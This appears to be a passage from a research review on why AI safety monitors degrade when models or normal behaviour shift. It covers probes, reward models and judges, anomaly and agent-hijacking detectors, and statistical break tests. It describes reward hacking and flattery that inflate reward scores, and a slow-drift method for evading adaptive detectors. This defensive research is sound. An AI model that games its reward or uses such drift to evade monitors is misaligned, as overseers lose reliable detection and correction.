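A more flexible map can give worse probes. Alpman and Altun compared maps between large models from different developers and found that regression and neural networks reproduced the paired activations more closely than a rotation did, but gave probes with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The regression compressed directions in which ordinary text varies little, and some probes depend on those directions. Dingeto also had more pairs per activation dimension, about 27, compared with at most eight for Alpman and Altun.

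Repairing a probe's ranking doesn't necessarily repair its threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested maps like Duan's on 27 updated models or datasets. The false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a regression map, and in 13 with a rotation. An operator who realigns the activations would still need to check the threshold and perhaps reset it.

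### Replications and contrary results

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also found that fine-tuning damages ordinary probes. When they trained two Qwen models to refuse requests, using only 256 or 512 examples, the probes' AUC fell by 5 to 10 percentage points on average across layers. They used XSTest, the same collection Duan used for the refusal probe, which was the most stable of Duan's four probes. At most 12% of Duan's fine-tuning tests on that probe produced a drop of at least 5 points. The two studies therefore disagree about which probes are safe from fine-tuning.

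Bakker and Louizos also built probes that held up better after updates. These probes use the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, rather than the activations themselves. The angles stay the same if all the activations rotate together, but a shift generally changes them. We would therefore expect these probes to do better if rotation caused much of the damage.

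The main contrary evidence is in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the same base on 800,000 examples. These updates are much heavier than Duan's adapters, yet the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

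The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. By the cosine rule, a 30-degree rotation should leave 87% of the gap between the two groups. On the reasoning models, where the direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the gap that a new probe could achieve, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. The angle, like the size of a shift, is therefore a poor guide to how much of the gap an old probe loses.

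The thresholds did less well. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement about AUC. Tsatsos chose the layers where the two groups were easiest to separate, while Duan included six fixed layers regardless of how well they separated the groups. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* also used the best layer for its main results, and its median drop after LoRA was 0.009, a quarter of Duan's. At other layers, some public updates lowered the AUC by as much as 0.106. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and training data, and no experiment has separated these causes.

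Duan worked alone, tested two models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and wrote the high-stakes prompts from templates. Leaving out those prompts makes the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning slightly stronger, with big drops in 2.5% of quantization tests, 48% of LoRA tests and 59% of QLoRA tests. The main results may understate the problem for monitors that check a model's answers, because in a small additional test of 12 combinations, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes on the prompts.

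## How do reward models and AI judges fail when the model they score changes?

Reward models and AI judges (language models prompted to grade responses) score text, so an update to the model that writes it affects their scores only by changing the responses. If the new responses all score half a point higher, a developer who only compares responses to the same prompt will notice no difference. Comparisons go wrong when a change raises some responses' scores more than others' without making those responses better. Training a language model on a reward model's scores tends to cause such changes. Economists described a similar problem in monetary policy in the 1970s.

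### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

Most reward models that learn from preferences use the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where *r* is the score and σ the logistic function, as in the training objective. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. If both scores fall by 0.5, to 0.7 and −0.1, the probability is still 69%. The size of the shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for every response to one prompt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made use of this when they compared reward models of different sizes. They moved each model's scores so that the original language model's responses averaged zero.

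A filter that accepts only scores above 1 does depend on the level of the scores. It accepts the first response before the shift and rejects it afterwards, although the ranking hasn't changed. Probe thresholds fail in the same way.

Now suppose that the reward model adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, regardless of content. If an updated language model pads the second response with 200 words, its score rises from 0.4 to 1.4, and the first response's probability of winning drops from 69% to 45%. Adding the same constant to every score can't fix this. But if the update had padded both responses by 200 words, both scores would have risen by 1 and the comparison would have stayed right. So the comparisons go wrong when lengths vary more among responses to the same prompt, not when average length alone rises. The reward model had this bonus before the update, but it was harmless because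 the old responses were all about equally long.

Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, also become less reliable when features other than length change, including the subject or difficulty of the questions and the format of the reasoning.

### Checking a judge against each new model

A judge can become unreliable even if the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) distinguishes a change in the prompts from a change in the relationship between a judge's scores and the actual quality of the answers. That relationship changes when a new model answers the old prompts in a different style and the judge is biased towards that style.

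Their method needs a measure of quality, *Y*, that is more trusted than the judge's score but also more expensive. They fit a function *f* on a sample of one model's responses to predict *Y* from the judge's score *S* and, optionally, other facts *X* such as the response's length. For each new model, they measure *Y* on a few responses and test whether the average of *Y* − *f*(*S*, *X*) is zero. This average residual corresponds to a forecaster's average error, so they are testing for a location shift.

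They tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5 gave the trusted scores, from 0 to 1. They fitted *f* to the responses of Llama 3.3 70B. *f* passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the same model with different instructions, and for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers, where the average residual was −0.31. The judge had greatly overrated these answers, though it still ranked this version last.

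The judge's raw scores also ranked models well but misestimated their quality. They put 91% of pairs of models in the right order, but for the four ordinary models, the 95% confidence intervals based on these scores never contained the true quality. Converting the scores with *f* raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only to 92%, or 94% if *f* took length into account. But with a suitable method for calculating the intervals, the conversion brought their coverage to about 95%.

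An unhelpful model is easier to detect than the bias found in a coding test, where GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new model. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels would give a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.065 but not one of 0.02. This check also can't reveal faults that the judge shares with the trusted measure, which was another language model in the main experiment.

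Label shift can also bias the converted scores. In a separate test on pairs of responses, the first response won 51% of the time. When Landesberg and Narayan fitted *f* to data in which the first response won 30% of the time, the estimates were too low by 0.14, and when it won 70% of the time, they were too high by 0.14. A correction based on the judge's error rates, which label shift leaves unchanged, was almost unbiased in both cases, but it was less precise than *f* when the win rates matched.

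### Moving a judge to a new task

A judge can fail even when its average residual is zero. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. These probabilities are accurate on the old task, but on the new task the answers rated 75% are correct a quarter of the time and those rated 25% are correct three-quarters of the time. Half the answers are correct on each task, so the average residual stays at zero, but the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter check that divides the scores into ten bands and tests the residuals in each.

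Afrin and Shihab then tested how well a correction fitted on one task works on another. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that answers from two small language models were correct, on eight tasks including school mathematics, coding and summarising. They ran 1,176 transfers, each a different combination of judge, answering model, old task and new task.

The table gives the main results, from 448 transfers with eight judges. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. It averaged 0.414 without correction. Of the two corrections, temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number, which changes only the slope, and Platt scaling also adds a constant.

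| What the correction adjusts | Data used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 24 answers from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Slope and constant | 24 answers from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Slope | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Slope and constant | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

The constant seems to transfer worse than the slope, as the economists' account would suggest. Adding a constant always made the results worse, partly because two numbers are harder to estimate than one from so few answers. But the results worsened by 0.095 when the constant came from the old task and by only 0.035 when it came from the new one. Noise alone would have produced the opposite pattern, because the old task supplied more answers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the slope fell to almost zero in a fifth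 of the old-task fits, so the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability.

Stronger judges had less to gain from reusing a correction from an old task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reusing the old slope and constant made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities on average, which were the most accurate to begin with.

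The difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks is a poor predictor of a bad transfer. Its correlation with the harm from the slope-and-constant correction was only 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 for the second model's answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the new task, and 16 of those are better used to fit a new correction. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal test that can prove a transferred correction is bad, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the bad ones.

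More accurate probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. In one test, the judge accepted an answer if its probability of being correct was at least 50%. A correction fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 50%, but the threshold stayed the same. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

The study provides little evidence about ranking. The AUC changed by 0.117 on average between tasks, but chance alone could produce a change of about that size with so few answers per task. Each transfer also changed the task but kept the same answering model, so only Landesberg and Narayan's tests deal directly with a change in the model being scored.

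### How a policy can undo the relationship it relies on

Unlike the models in these judge studies, a language model in training learns from the scores its reward model gives it. Central banks had already met a comparable difficulty. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* traces this statement, now known as Goodhart's law, to a paper on British monetary management. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in certain bank accounts, and restrict those accounts to restrain spending. Banks and their customers could then move to other kinds of account, and spending would no longer follow the amount in the restricted ones.

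Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People base decisions on what they expect the government to do, so a model fitted under one policy may not predict what they will do under another.

Lucas's example of the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, shows where such a model breaks. In a simplified version, output rises above its normal level by 0.5% for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. If they have long expected 2%, an economist will find that

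output gap = −1 + 0.5 × inflation,

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. According to this formula, a government that raised inflation to 6% would keep output 2% above normal. But once people expect 6%, the constant changes from −1 to −3 and the gap returns to zero. The slope is still 0.5, so the forecast fails because of a location shift.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, businesses can't immediately tell whether a price rise reflects demand for their own product or general inflation. If general inflation becomes more volatile, they attribute more of each price rise to inflation and increase production less.

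Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting the constants in line with recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than Lucas's argument, because Lucas left economists the option of modelling how people would react.

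Economists still disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a study by Rudebusch that found the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. It also cites Estrella and Fuhrer, who found that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable than simpler models based on past values.

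### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from responses that an earlier language model wrote. The longer ones may usually have been more thorough, which made length a useful sign of quality. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, including long ones that are not thorough, so length becomes a worse sign of quality. The scores themselves cause this break by changing the responses. Attackers also respond to monitors, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses the bias that arises when people pay to manipulate a prediction model's inputs.

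Even without any change in how responses are written, picking the highest scores makes them look better than they are. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the average quality of responses with a given score:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

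In this example, a response's expected quality is half its score. The best-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 on average, but its average quality is only 1.25. Taking the score at face value therefore overestimates quality by 1.25 points on average. Halving every score gives the right average, however many responses there are to choose from.

In this example, choosing from more responses always improves the result, but Gao and colleagues found that too much optimisation made responses worse. They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised language models against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

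When they picked the best of *n* responses, the true gain followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the original model's usual output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 12 responses gives a gain of 0.94. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

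Larger reward models and more training data led to better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty on the KL divergence, which developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point, worked no better than stopping training early.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted results from these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only cause.

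The most substantial recent extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain can grow only in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The proof combines two limits. A model that stays within a divergence of *K* can gain at most √(2*K*) standard deviations of quality. And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, so they can't help a developer do better than finding the best of those. The quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also implies that a developer should let the model move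 further from its starting point as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of *M*.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the truth, training smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and selecting from up to 8,192 responses. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, but for the smallest reward model, a formula based on log *M* without the square root fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a language model, so the rule is untested for reinforcement learning. The rule limits how much a developer can gain, but it can't be used to predict how steeply quality falls after the peak.

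It is unclear whether more capable language models over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared models of two sizes and found almost the same gap between the score and the true quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with earlier work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards, earning higher scores for worse results. It also cites a test of direct training in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

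*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a judge with more reasoning ability isn't necessarily more robust to optimisation. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less with each round. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can therefore be misleading. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their verdicts, and also trains language models on those verdicts to test how well the verdicts work as rewards.

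### Could a reward model pass an economist's test?

Economists can test whether a relationship still holds after a change of policy. In 1983 Robert Engle, Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced super exogeneity, which requires, among other things, that the parameters linking an outcome to its predictor stay the same when the process generating the predictor changes. In the Phillips curve example, an economist could add an indicator that equals 0 before the change of policy and 1 after it. The constant moved from −1 to −3, so the indicator would get a coefficient of −2, and the relationship would fail the test. If average inflation had never changed, the constant would have stayed at −1 and the relationship would have passed.

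Economists often don't know when the predictor's behaviour changed, so Hendry and Carlos Santos automated the search. Their procedure tries an indicator for every date in a model of the predictor, keeps those that matter, and checks whether they also matter in the equation for the outcome. *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?* (2023) used this approach on a model of the economy and the climate. Several volcanic variables mattered in the equations for the predictors but none did in the equation for the outcome, which supported the view that the relationship between them was stable.

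A developer could run a similar test on a reward model. They would save several versions of the language model during training, have each answer the same prompts, and collect trusted quality labels for a sample of the answers. They would then regress the quality labels on the reward model's score, adding an indicator for each version and that indicator multiplied by the score. The relationship passes the test if the coefficients on all these added terms are zero. Landesberg and Narayan's test covers only the indicators, which detect a change in the constant. The multiplied terms would detect a change in the slope, as in Afrin and Shihab's reversed case.

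This test could distinguish harmless selection from a real break. In the example where quality is half the score on average, picking the best of 16 responses doesn't change that relationship, so the reward model would pass. But suppose training teaches the language model to flatter the user, which adds 1 to every score and nothing to quality. The old relationship predicts that quality will rise by 0.5, which doesn't happen, so the reward model fails. It would still compare two equally flattering responses correctly, but not a flattering response with a plain one.

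The developer has some advantages over an economist, because they know when each version of the model was saved and can generate as many responses from it as they like. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Lindé argued in 2001 that tests of super exogeneity can't detect the Lucas critique in small samples. The developer can reduce that problem by paying for more labels.

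The test could also give a warning before quality starts to fall. With the invented values for Gao and colleagues' curve, the best of 12 responses is already 0.31 below a straight line extended from the first gains, although quality keeps rising until about 1,400 responses. But a reward model that passes at one stage of training may fail at the next, since later versions of the model it scores may find new ways to score well. The labels must also stay reliable for responses unlike any the labellers have seen. If the labellers too are impressed by length or flattery, the reward model will pass when it should fail.

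## What happens to an anomaly detector when normal behaviour changes?

When normal behaviour changes, an anomaly detector still compares new cases with its reference distribution, the trusted data collected before the change, so it raises false alarms until someone replaces the reference. It can also rank attacks as less suspicious than harmless cases, because the attacks may now look more like the old normal data. If the reference is updated automatically, the false alarms stop, but the detector can also come to treat a slowly developing attack as normal.

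### Measuring from the old centre

In an invented example, a detector counts the connections a computer opens each minute. The harmless counts in the reference data are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The detector flags any count more than 26 away from 100, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. One kind of attack disables some services, which lowers the mean to 60 and leaves the standard deviation at 10. The detector flags 92% of the minutes during such an attack.

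A software update then raises the harmless mean to 120. The detector still measures deviations from 100, much as an equilibrium-correction model keeps forecasting a return to an old mean, and it now flags 27% of harmless minutes. That rate will persist as long as the centre and the limit stay the same. An operator could restore the 1% rate by raising the limit from 26 to 43, but the detector would then catch only 38% of the attack minutes. Moving the centre to 120 and leaving the limit at 26 also restores the 1% rate, and the detector then catches nearly every minute of the attack.

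A change that moves every case equally leaves a linear probe's ranking intact, but it can alter a ranking by distance from the old normal mean. If the update also raises the counts during the attack by 20, to a mean of 80, attack and harmless minutes lie equally far from the old normal mean of 100, and the AUC falls from 0.995 to 0.5. A new attack with a mean of 100 would give an AUC of 0.14, because harmless minutes now lie further from 100 than the attack does.

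Many detectors use a more elaborate reference than a mean. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. Using only harmless images, they trained small networks to reconstruct the classifier's middle layers from its last one. Large reconstruction errors suggest tampering. They also set the error threshold using only harmless images, so it gives the intended false-positive rate only while later harmless images come from the same distribution.

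### Network traffic

The best-known long-run test is *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), which used traffic that 348 decoy computers at Kyoto University received between 2006 and 2015. It trained eleven anomaly detectors on the traffic up to 2010. Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to place normal traffic close to a single point, was the most accurate at first. Its AUC was 0.927 on other traffic from the training years, 0.870 on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and 0.345 on traffic from 2014 and 2015. In that last period, ten of the eleven detectors scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

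Both the normal traffic and the attacks had changed. DNS requests, which look up internet addresses, rose from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. By the last two years, normal traffic lay far from the training data, while attacks lay close to the normal traffic from the training years. The same situation gave an AUC of 0.14 in the invented example. The data are unusual, though, because decoys attract mostly attacks, which made up about 90% of the traffic. The AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a fixed threshold would have raised.

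In *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection*, Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026) changed only the harmless traffic. They tested four classifiers, trained on both normal traffic and labelled attacks, on encrypted messages between factory machines on a private 5G network. When devices lost their connection and rejoined the network, the false-positive rate rose from 3.5–4.9% to 8.0–9.2%, with no attack under way. Each ten-minute recording contained only two such events, and scores tended to rise during or just after them, so the rate at those moments was probably higher still. A new reference would be a poor remedy for such a brief change. Ha and colleagues propose reading the alarms alongside the network's connection records.

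### Malware detectors

Malware classifiers also learn from examples of both classes, but in the longest studies they mainly miss attacks rather than raise false alarms. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained classifiers on apps from the first two years, holding out the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

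| Test period | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.996 | 98% | 2.7% | 0.975 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.741 | 49% | 1.9% | 0.595 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.780 | 36% | 1.3% | 0.472 |

New malware families kept appearing, which explains much of this decline. Only ten families appeared in every year of the collection through 2024. F1 scores recovered between 2019 and 2022 before falling again. The main problem was poor ranking of malware above benign samples. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.78 gives a detection rate of only about 13% at a false-positive rate of 1.3%, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low detection rate.

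Haque and colleagues suggest that false positives stayed rare because harmless apps changed less than malware. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 859,000 apps from the same archive, casts doubt on this. It found that harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 state than malware had, especially in how their functions call one another. Another possible explanation is that these classifiers measure resemblance to old malware, not distance from old harmless apps. They would then pass a new app that resembles neither group, whether or not it is harmful, whereas an anomaly detector would flag it.

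Other detectors have deteriorated just as badly. In *Moirae* (2026), a malware classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 61.5% on apps from 2021. Both Android's software libraries and the malware had changed by then.

A model of normal behaviour has the advantage when attacks are new but normal behaviour stays the same. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a detector that learned from one day of harmless network traffic and reached an F1 score of 0.976 on attacks from the whole week. Two supervised detectors, trained on that day and the next with labelled attacks, reached 0.79 and 0.63. But normal traffic has little time to change in a week, so this is a weak test of how the detector handles such change.

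### AI agents and new tools

AI agents act by calling tools such as email or payment services, so their normal behaviour changes whenever a developer adds a tool. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, simulated this on records of agents' tool calls. They trained detectors on labelled sessions, some of which an attacker had hijacked. At test time, they replaced every tool's name with a marker for "unknown" and left the rest of each session unchanged, so no new kind of attack appeared.

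The false-positive rate of a detector that reads the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 74%, and its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. A simpler detector that counts calls to each tool had a smaller fall in AUC, from 0.879 to 0.787, but its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The thresholds no longer worked, and both detectors also got worse at ranking attacks above harmless sessions. The sequence detector's training included no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary, and happened to score harmless sessions as more like attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, though the AUC still fell to 0.794.

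Unfamiliar inputs don't always raise scores. When the researchers left one field of work at a time, such as medicine or banking, out of the training data, a detector that reads the full text of each step raised more false alarms in three fields and missed more attacks in the other two, banking and email. It caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking, compared with about 80% when it had trained on all the fields.

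Detectors did worse when the tools, tasks and attacks all changed at once. None of the detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions could rank sessions from a second collection better than chance, although the same designs worked when trained on the second collection. A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request, with no training on either collection, had an AUC of 0.93.

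These changes were simulated, but the same kind of false alarm occurs in live use. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the prompts an agent receives with fixed examples of good and bad behaviour. The monitor raised alerts on routine messages from the surrounding software, such as reminders, because they shared technical words with the bad examples. Skipping these messages cut false alerts by an estimated 80%.

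### A fixed reference or a moving one?

To reduce false alarms, an operator might let the reference follow the data. Suppose the centre in the invented example moves a tenth of the way towards the day's mean each day. The false-positive rate then falls from 27% to under 2% within two weeks of the software update, without anyone intervening.

An intruder can exploit this by raising the mean by one connection a day. The centre follows, so the mean never gets more than 10 connections ahead of it. After 100 days the computer opens an average of 200 connections a minute, twice the original number, yet the detector flags only about 5% of minutes. With the centre fixed at 100, it would have been flagging half of all minutes by day 26 and nearly all by day 50. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns of this weakness in widely used security software, whose statistical baselines can come to treat persistent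 odd behaviour as normal.

One defence is to take the reference from many users at once. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate reference for each online service from the largest group of similar connections to it. It also compares each new boundary with earlier ones, so that a brief fluctuation doesn't move the boundary. Moving this detector to a different network lowered its F1 score by at most 0.12 points out of 100, while earlier detectors lost 55 points on average. Under continuous observation it lost one point, while earlier detectors lost 33 even with periodic retraining. It also detected almost every attack in a month-long trial in which the attackers chose their own methods and timing.

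These are the strongest results for a moving reference, but they assume that attackers control fewer than half of the devices. That assumption may be reasonable inside a company, but it is harder to rely on for a public AI service, where one person can open many accounts. A month may also be too short to reveal an attack designed to shift the reference slowly.

A detector can also update its reference for normal behaviour while retaining some of what it learned from older data. Dragoi and colleagues trained one of their detectors on successive years of data and made each new version partly imitate the previous one. This raised the AUC by an average of about 3 percentage points over ordinary retraining, which is small compared with the detector's earlier fall from 0.85 to 0.28.

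A simpler precaution is to keep the original reference and compare every updated version with it. In the invented example, the centre would have moved from 100 to about 190 by day 100, which no single day's alarms would reveal. The comparison can't show whether an intruder or a series of harmless updates caused the move, so someone still has to investigate.

### How often to refresh, and who should approve it

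Frequent retraining helps, but much of the benefit may come from a minority of the retrainings. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish families of Android malware and divided each family's samples into chronological batches of 50. Without retraining, a neural network was 82% accurate on average. Retraining it for every batch raised this to 97%, and retraining it only when a test detected a change gave 95% with 58% fewer retrainings. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data. Each retraining also used labelled samples from the batch that triggered it, and an operator may not have those labels.

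Regular retraining on new labels may not stop a detector from getting worse over a decade. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that retrains every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps. Its F1 score still fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. Without retraining, none of their classifiers averaged above 0.5 in the last period. But a second method with the same monthly limit on new labels fell to 0.21, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as the schedule.

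People need to label only the traffic that has shifted. In the company network described in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections, about 3%, had shifted from one month to the next. Labelling only these saves work only if the system finds shifted cases reliably. In separate tests, it found roughly 80% of them.

Some shifts need no response. Tests that compare new data with old also react to changes that do a model no harm, as Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*. They propose a different method for models that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while still classifying some labelled old cases correctly. This is easier when the new data are unfamiliar to the model. Across 14 datasets, the method detected harmful shifts at least as well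 as competing methods and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. Their proof that it works covers only extreme shifts.

There is much less evidence on who should approve a refresh. Fu and colleagues leave the decision to the software. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) instead recommends that a large and lasting shift should lead to a fresh evaluation and controlled retraining, not automatic learning from unlabelled traffic. It also advises operators to track daily alert counts and check a sample of alerts by hand. The two approaches haven't been compared, but the slow intruder in the invented example is a reason to want a person's approval, since software given only unlabelled counts can't distinguish that intruder from a growing business.

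Developers of AI agents can plan a review whenever they add a tool. They can also measure, without labels, the share of an agent's calls that go to tools the detector has seen before. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, once that share fell to about half, the detector that counted calls to each tool ranked sessions no better than one that ignored tool names.

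## Which break tests can tell that a monitor has failed?

A test can show that a monitor has failed only if it uses the monitor's errors, and finding those errors requires labels. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's test for economic forecasts does this most directly, by comparing a model's recent losses with its past ones. Tests without labels detect changes in the inputs or the scores, and many such changes are harmless. An operator who tests every week also needs a method designed for repeated use, because an ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated.

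### New losses against old ones

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, made Clements and Hendry's idea of forecast failure precise enough to test. They define a forecast breakdown as a model's average loss being significantly higher on new data than on past data. The loss can be any measure of how bad an error is, such as the squared error of a growth forecast. For a monitor, the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

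Suppose a monitor was wrong on 5% of 2,000 labelled cases before deployment. Auditors later label 400 randomly chosen new cases and find that it was wrong on 8%. The surprise loss of each new case is its loss minus the average past loss, so it is 0.95 for an error and −0.05 for a correct verdict. The mean surprise loss over the 400 cases is 0.03. If the monitor were as good as before, it would be close to zero.

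The next step is to ask whether chance could produce a mean of 0.03. For a monitor that stays fixed and losses that are independent of one another, Giacomini and Rossi's formula becomes

*t* = *d* / √(*s*²(1 + *n*/*m*)/*n*),

where *d* is the mean surprise loss, *s*² the variance of the new losses, *n* the number of new cases and *m* the number of old ones. The term *n*/*m* allows for the uncertainty in the old average. Here *s*² is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, the standard error is 0.0149 and *t* is 2.02. The test reports a breakdown at the 5% level if *t* exceeds 1.645, so this monitor has broken down. The test is one-sided because a monitor that makes fewer errors than expected hasn't failed.

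With only 100 audited cases, the same rise in the error rate goes undetected. The table shows how the result depends on the number of audits. The last column gives the approximate chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 8%.

| Audited cases | Standard error | *t* if 8% are errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 1.08 | 29% |
| 250 | 0.018 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.015 | 2.02 | 65% |
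| 700 | 0.012 | 2.52 | 81% |

A common alternative pools the old and new losses to estimate the variance. It gives *t* = 2.40 for 400 cases and 1.33 for 100, which leads to the same decisions at the 5% level. At the 1% level, where the limit is 2.33, the 400 cases count as a breakdown with the pooled estimate but not with the other one.

The old cases shouldn't be cases the developer used to train the monitor, because overfitting would make the later losses look surprisingly large. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this effect for linear models, but the developer can avoid the effect by setting aside labelled cases before training.

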